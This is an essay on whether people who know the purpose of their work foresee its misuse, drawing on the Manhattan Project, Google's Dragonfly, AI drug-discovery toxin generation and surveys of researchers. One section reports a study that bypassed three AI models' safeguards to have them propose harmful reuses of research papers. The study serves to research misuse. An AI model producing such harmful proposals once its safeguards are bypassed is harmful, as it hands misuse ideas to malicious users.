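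The published paper may still leave out the military aim stated in the call. In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" for surveillance from unmanned ground vehicles. The software had to recognise simple actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building. A researcher could publish that part of the work as "action recognition", with a benchmark and a score, without mentioning its military use. Widder and colleagues did not follow the calls through to the resulting papers, so they can't say how often this happens. They say they aim more to trace how military problems become research problems than to attribute intent to anyone.

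### Promised rescues

Researchers can hide the use of their work by naming a more attractive one. Jackson and Scott (2026), in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, call this "sidepromising", where academics develop harmful technology while advertising its hypothetical benefits and playing down or ignoring its harms.

Jackson and Scott's main example is search and rescue. The phrase appears in 155 papers from one leading robotics conference over the past 20 years. They point out that much of this research deals only with the search, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone who doesn't want to be found. One set of training images for rescue drones shows people running, or apparently hiding under cars. A flood might leave somebody under a car, but people also run and hide from drones they think will hurt them. Jackson and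 Scott say that researchers often present face recognition as a neutral classification problem and treat higher accuracy as good in itself, although police and armed forces widely use the technology.

The paper is an openly political work in progress, and Jackson and Scott chose the examples themselves. Their count of 155 includes papers that mention search and rescue only in passing, and they did not trace what became of the research. Drones have taken part in a few hundred rescue operations, so some of the promised benefits are real. Some authors also state other uses openly. The designers of TerminatorBot, a robot 40 millimetres tall that a soldier could fire from a grenade launcher, listed surveillance and military reconnaissance alongside search and rescue.

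*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found a similar mixture in the passages where AI researchers discuss how their work might affect society. Some listed only positive consequences. Others named surveillance, and one group wrote that its work, like any method of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), might have military uses.

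Jackson and Scott do not think researchers are necessarily misleading anyone on purpose. Peer reviewers want to see a benefit to society, while many funders want something useful to an army or a profitable industry, so an author has good reason to write about the hiker, and may come to believe it. Jackson and Scott add that the people who know a technology best also have the strongest incentive not to predict its misuse.

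### Being deceived and not asking

A researcher who says "I didn't know what it was for" may have been deceived or may never have tried to find out. Either could be telling the truth, so it helps to consider what would have happened if they had sincerely asked. The deceived researcher would probably have received another false answer, while the other could have learned the purpose with reasonable effort.

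In February 1971, Stanford University faculty held 96 research contracts and 15 development contracts with the Department of Defense. Glantz, Albers and other investigators compared the professors' descriptions of these projects with the Defense Department's descriptions (*Department of Defense R & D in the University*, 1974). The professors wrote about fundamental scientific questions, while the Defense Department's records often gave a specific military objective for the same work.

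One project concerned amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms have no regular arrangement. The Army's record linked it to the light-sensitive parts of night-vision devices. The professor in charge called this "a misstatement of the facts" and denied any connection. The Army Research Office's chief scientist could see why he felt that way, but insisted the connection existed. "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder," he said. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, also quotes this remark and writes that such discrepancies struck the Stanford students most.

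Glantz and Albers reject the possibility that officials invented the military use in the Army's description. Officials had a motive to do so, because Congress had recently required every defence research project to have "a direct and apparent relationship" to a military function. But most of the contracts were older than the rule, and military scientists had to confirm that a proposal was relevant before the department would fund it. The department could also be selective, since it received between four and ten proposals for each one it accepted. The professor later acknowledged that his work might conceivably help with night vision, but thought this no more likely than if a civilian agency had paid for it.

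Nobody seems to have deceived him. The Army had described its interest in night vision in a booklet of research themes, and the proceedings of its conference on night-vision research include one of his papers. He could have known what the Army hoped for, and he may have known but disagreed that his work would provide it.

In other cases a professor would have had to ask the sponsor, because the research problem gave no clue. The Navy supported a superconducting particle accelerator at Stanford even though most of the physics had no apparent military application. It was interested in the refrigeration, because cooling equipment on that scale could lead to more compact and efficient radar and electronic warfare systems. The physicists could have described their research goals completely without revealing why the Navy was paying. Even asking would not always have been enough, because the detailed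 military requirements behind many contracts were classified.

The department also made it easy for professors not to ask about military uses. Its brochures did not require them to explain the military relevance of their proposals, and its own officials wrote that part for internal use. According to a news report in Science that Glantz and Albers quote, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said that the department might lose top scientific talent if it required such statements. The professors' lack of curiosity was useful to the department, though this falls short of deception because nobody told them anything false.

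A professor who applies for the Vannevar Bush fellowship today can read about its national-security aims in the call, and researchers who test an "object" detector on pedestrians can see the pedestrians in their own images. Neither can plausibly claim to have been deceived about these facts, though they may still not know who will use the work. A data worker whose platform hides the client's name is in a much weaker position because they have nobody to ask.

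Telling people the purpose helps those who cannot find it out, but it does much less for a researcher who already has the funding call and prefers not to think about it. For such researchers, Jackson and Scott suggest changing what journals and conferences accept. Reviewers would stop taking promised benefits at face value, and authors who wrote, for example, that a robot would be useful for search and rescue would have eight years to add a citation confirming it. If they did not, the publisher would delete the claim or add a sentence saying that it had not come true. Nobody has tested whether this would make authors more candid about the other uses of their work.

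## What happens to safety work when the purpose is withheld?

People who hide a project's purpose usually hide other information too. Where an effect on safety can be traced, withholding that other information seems to have done most of the damage. Workers at a wartime uranium plant did not know how their material behaved in water. Soldiers running calculating machines at Los Alamos did not know what their numbers represented. Google's privacy reviewers knew exactly what a secret search engine was for, but nobody told them about the meeting where they could have argued about the project, so they missed it.

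### Green water at Oak Ridge

From 1943 the US Army built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. A separate laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was designing the bomb. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of that laboratory, explains that the military normally protected secrets by compartmentalisation. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide in advance which facts are relevant to whom, and may not know enough to decide well.

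In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them had no idea what they were doing. William Wilcox, a young chemist there, worked with uranium that people referred to only as "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2005)*.

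Oak Ridge also had to measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and it kept getting this wrong despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see why. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. A visit to investigate measurement errors had uncovered a safety hazard.

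The Army had already considered the danger but underestimated it. Its planners knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed (Feynman remembers "20 kilograms or whatever it was") and concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, so a much smaller amount of uranium can sustain a chain reaction in water.

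When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, at least one of these splits another nucleus. The new neutrons start out very fast. In a lump of metal, many of them escape through the surface without splitting anything, so it takes a large lump to sustain the reaction. In water, they keep colliding with hydrogen nuclei, which slow them down a lot because they weigh about the same as a neutron. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, so a solution can sustain a chain reaction with much less uranium than a bomb needs. Feynman often uses the word "explode" for this. The solution won't explode like a bomb, but the burst of radiation can kill people nearby.

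Feynman first puts the dangerous amount of uranium in water at less than a tenth of the dry amount, then corrects himself to a hundredth. A later accident supports his claim that the amount is smaller in water. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* reports that in 1961, at a chemical processing plant in Idaho, a solution passed from a vessel of a safe shape into one of an unsafe shape and started a chain reaction. The solution contained 8 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half the amount the Army planners had in mind. Less might have been enough, so the accident doesn't show how much smaller the dangerous amount is in water. It does show that shape matters as well as quantity, because the same solution had been safe in the first vessel.

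The planners' mistake complicates the usual argument for telling people what their work is for. They knew about the bomb and went wrong by reasoning from it. They lacked a fact about water that was common knowledge at Los Alamos.

### Rules without reasons

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely collect in one place. Robert Christy's group worked on uranium in solution and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went.

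He found that things were worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed the many boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks could be dangerous together even if each was safe alone. Somebody responsible for only one room could have followed every local rule and still missed this. The engineer who writes only the similarity score for a pedestrian counter is in much the same position if another team stores the scores and a third attaches names to them.

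The fairly simple remedies were to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the solutions and to keep the boxes apart. Before the meeting, a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman refused. He said people could not obey "a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works", and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge was fully informed. Oppenheimer had told him to use the line about responsibility if the right people didn't come to the meeting. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

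Feynman doesn't explain why rules alone would fail, but it is easy to imagine. A worker told to keep boxes a certain distance apart, but not told why, would probably not count the boxes behind the wall or worry about a tank of water next to them. No list of rules could cover every such arrangement.

In 1972, Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos made a more general argument about regulation, which Schlesser (1997) reprints for a training course in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*. Paxton warned that inflexible rules can lead to awkward procedures that people then improvise around. When a distant authority controls the details, workers may also become less alert because they assume "Someone else is taking care of us." Paxton was not writing about secrecy, so his argument independently supports Feynman's point about rules but not Feynman's story.

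In his talk, Feynman explained what happens when too many neutrons come together, why slow ones are more effective and how cadmium absorbs them. The Oak Ridge staff then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers began to redesign the plants. A few months later they showed him blueprints for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve would let a dangerous amount of material accumulate.

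Feynman couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes up and down the pages and told him he had found a problem. He tells this as a joke about his luck, but it is also evidence that knowing the reasons for a safety rule doesn't remove the need for a second look. The engineers understood the physics and had adopted a good rule, but they missed a place where their design broke it until an outsider asked about it.

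Oak Ridge later became a centre for this kind of safety work. In early 1946 a team from there went to Los Alamos to measure how much enriched uranium could safely accumulate in its equipment. Oak Ridge eventually measured more than 22,000 arrangements that could just sustain a chain reaction, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. Not all of this work can be credited to Feynman's lecture, because the measurements became necessary once the plants were producing enriched uranium in quantity.

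### How much of this was secrecy's fault

The story of the visit comes from Feynman's own memoir, published about thirty years later. The other sources support the background but not the conversations. Paxton's early history of the subject, also in Schlesser's course notes, confirms that wartime engineers had to design plants without guidance on preventing accidental chain reactions. But he gives a different reason: experimenters could not do the necessary tests until they had enriched uranium and plutonium. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) dates the first arrival of that material to late 1944. Until then, even Los Alamos could only calculate the dangerous amounts.

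Both explanations can be true. Nobody yet had good measurements, but physicists at Los Alamos already knew the principle that water makes uranium more dangerous, and the Army's policy kept it from the people wheeling the tank at Oak Ridge. That principle alone was enough to show that the planners' reassurance was wrong.

Paxton also describes how the plant that processed reactor fuel at Hanford, in Washington State, coped without the measurements. Its designers had left enough margin to run it conservatively at first and adapt when better information arrived. A wide margin can make up for some ignorance, provided somebody knows which quantity needs it. The Oak Ridge planners also thought they had a wide margin, but they had measured it against the amount of material needed for a bomb.

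Workers did not need to know where the solution would end up to handle it safely, but they did need to know some neutron physics. The Army could in principle have shared that physics without mentioning the bomb, but the physics itself revealed a good deal, so secrecy about the purpose put safety at risk. Feynman describes the colonel's decision as being about whether information on how the bomb worked should be in the plant at all.

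### The machine room at Los Alamos

Feynman's other story about secrecy comes from Los Alamos. By 1944 the physicists there needed to simulate implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The calculations were too long to do by hand, so the laboratory used IBM business machines that it had ordered for work on a different bomb design. These read numbers from punched cards and added or multiplied them. The operators took a deck of cards through about a dozen steps on different machines to move the simulation forward by one instant, then repeated the steps for the next.

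Most of the operators at the Los Alamos computing facility were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, and nobody had told them what the numbers they worked with represented. The Army had chosen them for their technical ability, and Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, notes that their unit had the highest average score on the Army's general classification test.

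By Feynman's account, the group had done three problems in the nine months before he took over. Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the project to the operators, who were excited to learn that they were helping to fight a war. They now understood that a higher pressure in the results meant more energy released, and they began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. The group did nine problems in the next three months, and Feynman concludes that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was".

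Feynman's own account suggests other explanations for the speedup. The group had just lost a supervisor, Stanley Frankel, who according to Feynman had stopped supervising and was making a machine print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. Almost any attentive replacement might have speeded up the work. The group also began running two or three problems at once, with cards of different colours, so that machines no longer stood idle. This raised the number of problems finished each month without making any single problem quicker. Feynman explained this to Christy, who wanted an urgent result and had assumed that a group producing nearly two problems a month could do one in two or three weeks.

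Whether the coloured cards count against Feynman's conclusion depends on what prompted the idea. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, says the soldiers thought of it after the lecture. If the lecture prompted them, the extra output is part of its effect. But anyone in the room could see a machine standing idle without knowing about the bomb, so the soldiers might have had the idea anyway.

Both historians report a smaller improvement than Feynman does, drawing on laboratory records and other people's recollections as well as his. Lewis counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived, while Feynman remembers three. Archer reports less than one problem a month before the lecture and 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. That is at least a threefold increase, well below Feynman's ninefold one.

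Archer also reports a change that Feynman doesn't mention. In November 1944 the group started using specially built IBM machines that replaced some slow work by hand. The machines could multiply three numbers together, and two of them could also divide. Archer says Frankel left in January 1945 and the lecture was probably in April. On those dates, the group had worked with the better machines and the new supervisor for months before the lecture, yet it finished nothing in March. But Archer seems to have chosen April partly because March was so bad, and if so, the timing can't be used to show that the lecture changed the group's output. Lewis gives no date but places the lecture just after the first problem, which could put it most of a year earlier. By April 1945, the first test of the bomb, in July, also gave the operators a reason to hurry.

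A group one floor up provides a rough comparison. About 25 people, at first mostly women, did calculations there on desk machines, and Lewis says that nobody told them what the work was for. In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived, they rehearsed the implosion calculation with one person adding, another multiplying, and so on. They reached the speed that the physicists had predicted for the machines. In a race against the machines the following month, they kept level for about two days, until they got tired. Reorganising the work was enough to make them much faster, without their being told its purpose.

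They did know something about the purpose, though. Some of them were married to project scientists. In a recording that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History holds, one person who did calculations there on desk machines told an interviewer that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly, but added, "I didn't ask any questions."

Speed is also different from safety. The machine room's closest equivalent to safety work was catching errors. The operators noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, then their neighbours in the one after. Instead of starting again, they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake, which caught up with the main deck and corrected it. To see that this would work, they had to understand how the numbers depended on one another, but they didn't need to know that the numbers described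 a bomb.

Feynman's lecture gave the people in the machine room both a reason to care and an explanation of the figures, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The explanation is probably more useful to an engineer looking for hazards, since enthusiasm for winning a war would not help anyone notice an implausible pressure. Feynman doesn't report anyone in the machine room using their new knowledge to ask what the bomb would do to people.

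### Dragonfly

In early 2017 Google engineers began work on Dragonfly, a prototype search engine for China that would comply with government censorship. It would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest". It would also link searches to users' phone numbers and track their location.

The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* reports that Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff on the project. Managers told some of them they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project. Executives avoided taking written notes at high-level meetings.

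The people responsible for safety were among those who knew the project's purpose. In January 2017, Google asked Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years, to produce the privacy review. The project's privacy and security teams had six to eight people in total. They wanted to check whether hackers, including state hackers, could get into the system, whether users would control their own data, and whether the design might lead users to reveal personal information by accident. According to Zunger, Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, responded, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

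The reviewers easily foresaw the main danger. At a February meeting, executives disclosed that the system would rely on a Chinese partner with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai, where the government could readily access people's search records. Zunger told the managers that users might be interrogated or detained for looking up banned information. The review, more than a dozen pages long, concluded that Google would be expected to operate as part of China's system of policing and surveillance, and would find it hard or impossible to refuse government requests there or to tell users what happened to their data.

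This depended on knowing where the system would run and under whose laws. A reviewer who had seen only an abstract version of the problem, such as "filter search results against a list and store queries by user", might have worried about hackers but could hardly have written about Chinese police. Dragonfly is some evidence that knowing the setting helps people foresee misuse.

It made little visible difference to the project at the time. Zunger planned to present the findings to the company's leaders, including its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but the meeting kept being postponed. It took place in late June 2017 without Zunger or the security team, who didn't know about it. Zunger believed this was deliberate. He was already leaving for another job and doesn't know what happened to the report.

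Secrecy also affected how people on the project could work together. Zunger says that managers separated the Dragonfly teams and discouraged them from talking to each other, even about technical matters, except through Beaumont's team. He was used to open communication within Google's other confidential projects. According to three of The Intercept's sources, Beaumont told employees on the project that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had told Chinese officials he wanted to return to the market. The teams had instructions not to discuss this directly with Brin, Pichai or other senior leaders. Brin later told staff he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press reported it. Two sources suspected that Beaumont had exaggerated Brin's support to reassure them, in which case senior leaders may have been missing facts too.

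### The search data

The privacy staff knew what Dragonfly was for, but not all the data it was using. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent people to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* reports, citing two people, that Dragonfly engineers had obtained large sets of the queries typed there. The engineers ran sample queries through Google, checked which websites in the results were blocked by China's firewall, and built a list of thousands of sites for Dragonfly to remove.

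Google's privacy staff normally had to review any such analysis of people's searches, but they learned of this one only after The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. They confronted the executives in charge, and after several discussions Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers switched to Chinese-language queries from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these queries were a poor guide to what people in China searched for. By December 2018, when the dispute became public, Google had moved several groups off the project, and two sources said work on it had effectively ended.

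The privacy staff had much more effect in 2018 than Zunger's report seems to have had in 2017. They could point to a specific procedure that the project had broken, while Zunger had asked executives to accept a judgement about a political risk. They also benefited from press coverage of Dragonfly. Fourteen human rights organisations had condemned the project, some Google employees had protested, and American politicians of both parties had criticised it. The Intercept's sources also blamed the leaks and the backlash for the decision to shelve it, so the privacy team was not solely responsible. Without any publicity, an internal objection to the data use in 2017 might have had no more effect than Zunger's report.

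Both reports come from one outlet and rely heavily on people who opposed the project. Of the four people who described the review, only Zunger is named. The other three corroborated his account of Beaumont's attitude, but Zunger had left before the argument about the search data. Google declined to answer questions and Beaumont did not respond. Pichai said publicly that Dragonfly was an experiment that might never launch, but staff said managers had told them to prepare for a launch between January and April 2019. The outline of the story is probably right, but Zunger inferred the motives behind the missed meeting.

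### How far three cases can go

We know about these cases because people chose to tell them, and people are more likely to tell a story in which secrecy nearly caused a disaster than one in which nothing happened. Feynman says little about the people at the desk calculators, who worked well without his lecture. There may be many compartmentalised projects in which the missing information made no difference.

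Feynman's memory also calls for some caution. Historians who counted the machine room's problems found that output did rise, but he was wrong by a wide margin about how much. The same caution is sensible with his Oak Ridge story. The danger was real and the staff didn't understand it, but the plant may not have been quite as close to blowing up as he says.

Researchers who knew the purpose of their work also had accidents. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities* reports that in June 1945, at Los Alamos, water seeped between small blocks of enriched uranium during an experiment and set off a chain reaction. The Oak Ridge planners had missed this effect until Los Alamos explained it to them. The Los Alamos experimenters understood the physics well enough, but Paxton records that wartime urgency led them to keep assembling such material by hand until a second fatal accident killed Louis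 Slotin, who had been advising on the Oak Ridge experiments.

More importantly, none of the cases shows people failing to build a safeguard against misuse because they did not know the purpose of their work. The danger at Oak Ridge was an accident, not misuse, and the operators at Los Alamos were doing calculations rather than looking for hazards. Dragonfly's reviewers knew the purpose and foresaw the misuse, but could not get anyone to act on it. Oak Ridge is fairly good evidence for a narrower claim, that people who divide up information can easily misjudge which facts others need to stay safe. To test the broader claim, someone would have to give several teams the same job, tell only some of them its purpose, and compare the hazards each team found and the safeguards it built.

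## Do researchers foresee misuse when they know the purpose?

Without a direct comparison of informed and uninformed teams, the best evidence comes from people who know what their work is for. Many of them don't think about misuse until somebody asks, and many who do think about it take no precautions. Hidden purposes therefore explain some of the missing safety work, but less than people worried about purpose-blind development assume.

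### The drug designers

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. Its scientists knew their software's purpose because they had chosen it. As part of their work, they predict which molecules would be toxic so that they can avoid them. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI.

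*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides Ekins prepared as the company's chief executive, reproduces his team's published account. The team wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us." They were vaguely aware of security concerns about germs and poisons but assumed these did not apply to them because they worked on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think of misuse.

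Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that the invitation puzzled him and his colleagues at first. Within five minutes of discussing it, they realised that a model for avoiding toxic molecules could also be used to find them. They tried this, and in less than six hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. Some were known chemical warfare agents missing from the training data, and the model predicted that others would be more toxic than any known agent.

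The team worked entirely on a computer, made none of the molecules, and did not check whether anyone else could make them. Urbina acknowledged that some of the predictions would be wrong. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, doubted that more toxic weapons would make much difference, since the existing ones are already very toxic. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) distinguish whether an AI system can serve a harmful use at all, how well it does so, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. The experiment is mainly evidence about whether a system can serve a harmful use at all.

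The five minutes matter more to the question of foresight than the 40,000 molecules, because the scientists already had all the knowledge they needed and nobody had asked them to use it. They wrote that they had not been trained to think about misuse and that machine-learning research did not require it. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery community's shock surprised him more than the result did. He thought reversing a prediction this way should be a fairly natural test. He advises a British programme for AI start-ups that requires every company to say in its first weeks how people might misuse its technology.

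Knowing the purpose may even have made the misuse harder to see. The scientists blamed their naivety partly on their good intentions, since they had always been trying to keep toxicity out of their molecules. They said this in hindsight, and a team with no particular purpose in mind might have missed the problem too. But other researchers have repeatedly reasoned the same way.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

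In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. In about 10% of papers the authors effectively opted out, often with a phrase such as "not applicable". The organisers allowed this for work that was very theoretical, or so general that the authors foresaw no particular application.

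Differences between subjects give a rough idea of whether having a use in mind helps researchers foresee misuse. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers, and the average statement was 117 words long in theory papers and 203 in applications papers. Authors with a use in mind therefore engaged more with the question, but the organisers had practically invited theorists to skip it, and a longer statement does not necessarily show more foresight. Among applied papers, computer-vision statements averaged only 166 words, although research in that field often appears in surveillance patents. Statements in language papers averaged 223 words, even without GPT-3's very long one.

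*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* looks more closely at a random sample of 300 statements. Authors mentioned privacy in 58 of them, sometimes to say their work would protect it. In 18, they discussed effects on the media, especially fake news and faked images or video. In 27, they suggested that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, harmful or ethical consequences. The paper gives no total for statements that named a malicious use, so we can't say how many authors foresaw one.

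Some authors considered misuse and dismissed it. One group argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available, because it only improved on existing capabilities. This may well be true of a single paper, but if a hundred groups each make a small improvement, they can all make the same argument while the technology becomes much easier to misuse.

The statements also show only what authors were willing to print. The organisers said they could reject papers on ethical grounds, although not because of the impact statement alone, so an author who had thought of a harmful use had some reason to leave it out. An author who had not thought about the question could copy the official guidance's sample sentence saying that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence, and some authors did. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most of whom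 had submitted papers to the conference, the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, and the checklist was still in use in 2026. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces the current guidance, which gives disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of malicious or unintended uses. Under this guidance, authors should answer "N/A" only if their work has no societal impact.

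*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this answer, but the explanation beside it describes a practical benefit, a more efficient way to understand how a model's training is configured. The authors add that they don't discuss misuse because their method is a tool for understanding neural networks. They may be right that it would be hard to misuse, and one paper can't show how common such answers are. But their reason is based on what they want the method to do, and the drug designers had also relied on their good intentions.

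### "That's important, but"

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for *That's important, but*. They chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. Eighteen said their work had already had unintended consequences. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but none proactively looked for them. Ten said they didn't spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

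The reasons these 20 people gave help to explain why knowing the purpose doesn't lead to more foresight. Many assumed that well-meant research would do little harm. One said it made no sense to worry about negative consequences because the research was meant to reduce an existing problem. But 20 people are too few to represent computer science, and unintended consequences include accidents as well as misuse.

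Another researcher had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not foreseen this, but came to terms with it afterwards because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The researcher knew at least part of the sponsor's interest, and took it as a reason to accept the outcome rather than to prevent it.

Others thought somebody else was checking. Several relied on their university's ethics board, but these boards protect research participants, and US rules bar them from reviewing a study's wider effects on society. Students expected their supervisors to notice problems, while some professors believed students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

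Supervisors sometimes caught a problem. One student's supervisor turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses. But junior researchers often worked alone or with only a supervisor, so few people were likely to object. Several participants wanted guidelines, examples of past mistakes and advice on which outside experts to call. They also said universities reward fast publication. Impact statements do little to change this, because researchers write them after designing the study, and one participant said most reviewers don't seriously consider them when deciding whether to accept a paper.

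In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap when they surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 256 people who began the survey in 2022, 48 completed it. Among those who completed it, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, and 22.7% said they tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

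People who finish a survey about dual use probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so concern in the field as a whole may be lower. But the respondents, like the drug designers, could foresee misuse when asked. They readily told Kaffee and colleagues that their own tasks could be used for manipulation, surveillance, fraud and censorship, among other harms.

### Seeing the harm and leaving it to others

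Researchers don't always guard against the misuse they foresee. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Although the potential for harm is obvious, only 57% of the papers acknowledged dual use and only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure.

Acknowledging dual use may still encourage precautions. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% of the papers that acknowledged it (about seven of 31) and 4% of those that didn't (about one of 23), but these are too few papers to rule out chance. General advice on defence was clearly more common in papers that acknowledged dual use, at 52% against 9%. Precautions may also be more common than these figures suggest, because 43% of the papers came without their code, and some researchers may have withheld it for safety without saying so.

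Sometimes engineers see a harm but don't think it is theirs to prevent. One engineer interviewed by Widder and Nafus compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines. If a customer used one to make gun barrels, he didn't know how he could stop the harm, because "I didn't make the gun". Another engineer built machine translation demonstrations from components that other people had written. He did not take full responsibility for those components, and he thought the client who deployed the finished service was ultimately responsible for biased translations. He expected any engineer who adapted his work to know about bias already.

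*No One to Blame* (2026), a study of why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for AI, quotes a machine-learning engineer's example of how developers might explain themselves: "I am just using someone else's component." This engineer could pass responsibility to both his suppliers and his customers.

The pipe-machine engineer has already thought of guns, but telling him that a particular customer makes them might help, because he could refuse to sell to that customer. Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that engineers closer to the final use have more control of this kind. The technical lead who was glad not to deal with his firm's defence clients was confident that the firm would always vet its customers to some extent. The firm could then act on knowledge that he preferred not to have.

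### Can AI do the imagining?

If researchers don't look for misuse, they could have an AI model do it. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) chose 51 papers on language technology that they thought people could misuse, including plainly well-intentioned work on fairness and other subjects. They bypassed the safeguards of three AI models from different companies, and each model then proposed a harmful reuse of every paper. Every model produced proposals that looked technically plausible, which suggests that imagining a misuse doesn't require inside knowledge of a sponsor's plans.

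Hashemi and colleagues then had each model score all of the proposals, including its own, for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. On a 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4.1 gave an average overall score of about 4.4, Grok-3 about 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. The three models agreed most closely on harmfulness. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that AI models aren't yet reliable judges of such proposals and that people need to assess them.

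The different averages alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. Models can differ in strictness and still rank the proposals in the same order, and the study doesn't report whether these did. It does report one clear error by GPT-4.1, which overlooked a missing dataset name that the other two models noticed. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better judges.

A larger gap in the study is that no human experts scored the proposals and nobody tried to carry them out. The team also didn't include papers that seemed harmless. A model that can make any paper sound dangerous would be of little use to researchers, who need to know which few of many imaginable misuses deserve a safeguard. Knowing who is likely to use the work and what they want from it would help researchers decide.

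### What the purpose adds

Researchers who know the purpose of their work can clearly still fail to foresee its misuse. Whether they need to know the purpose depends on the misuse. Some misuses can be foreseen from the capability alone. For example, anyone who knows that a model predicts toxicity can ask what would happen if somebody wanted a toxic molecule. Other misuses depend on who will run the system and where, as Google's privacy reviewers found with Dragonfly. To foresee those, people need to know at least the setting, which they often learn from the stated purpose.

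Even people who know the purpose need time and some training to think about misuse, and a reason to report what they find. Goldstein and Sastry point out that nobody can assess a misuse that nobody has thought of. To find more misuses, they suggest asking experts in different fields, studying past incidents and working through existing lists of risks. A company's own staff know its systems best, but they may play down risks, or not look for new ones, if they believe management wants to release a product. Goldstein and Sastry think outside testers may feel less pressure. But a company may make these testers sign non-disclosure agreements, which could discourage them from speaking publicly about what they find.

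The Spiez Laboratory was well placed to ask the drug designers about misuse because it knew about chemical weapons and had no drug to sell. Ekins now recommends weighing benefits and risks before a project starts, including whether anyone should do the work at all. Researchers would then consider misuse routinely, without needing an invitation like the one from the Swiss laboratory.

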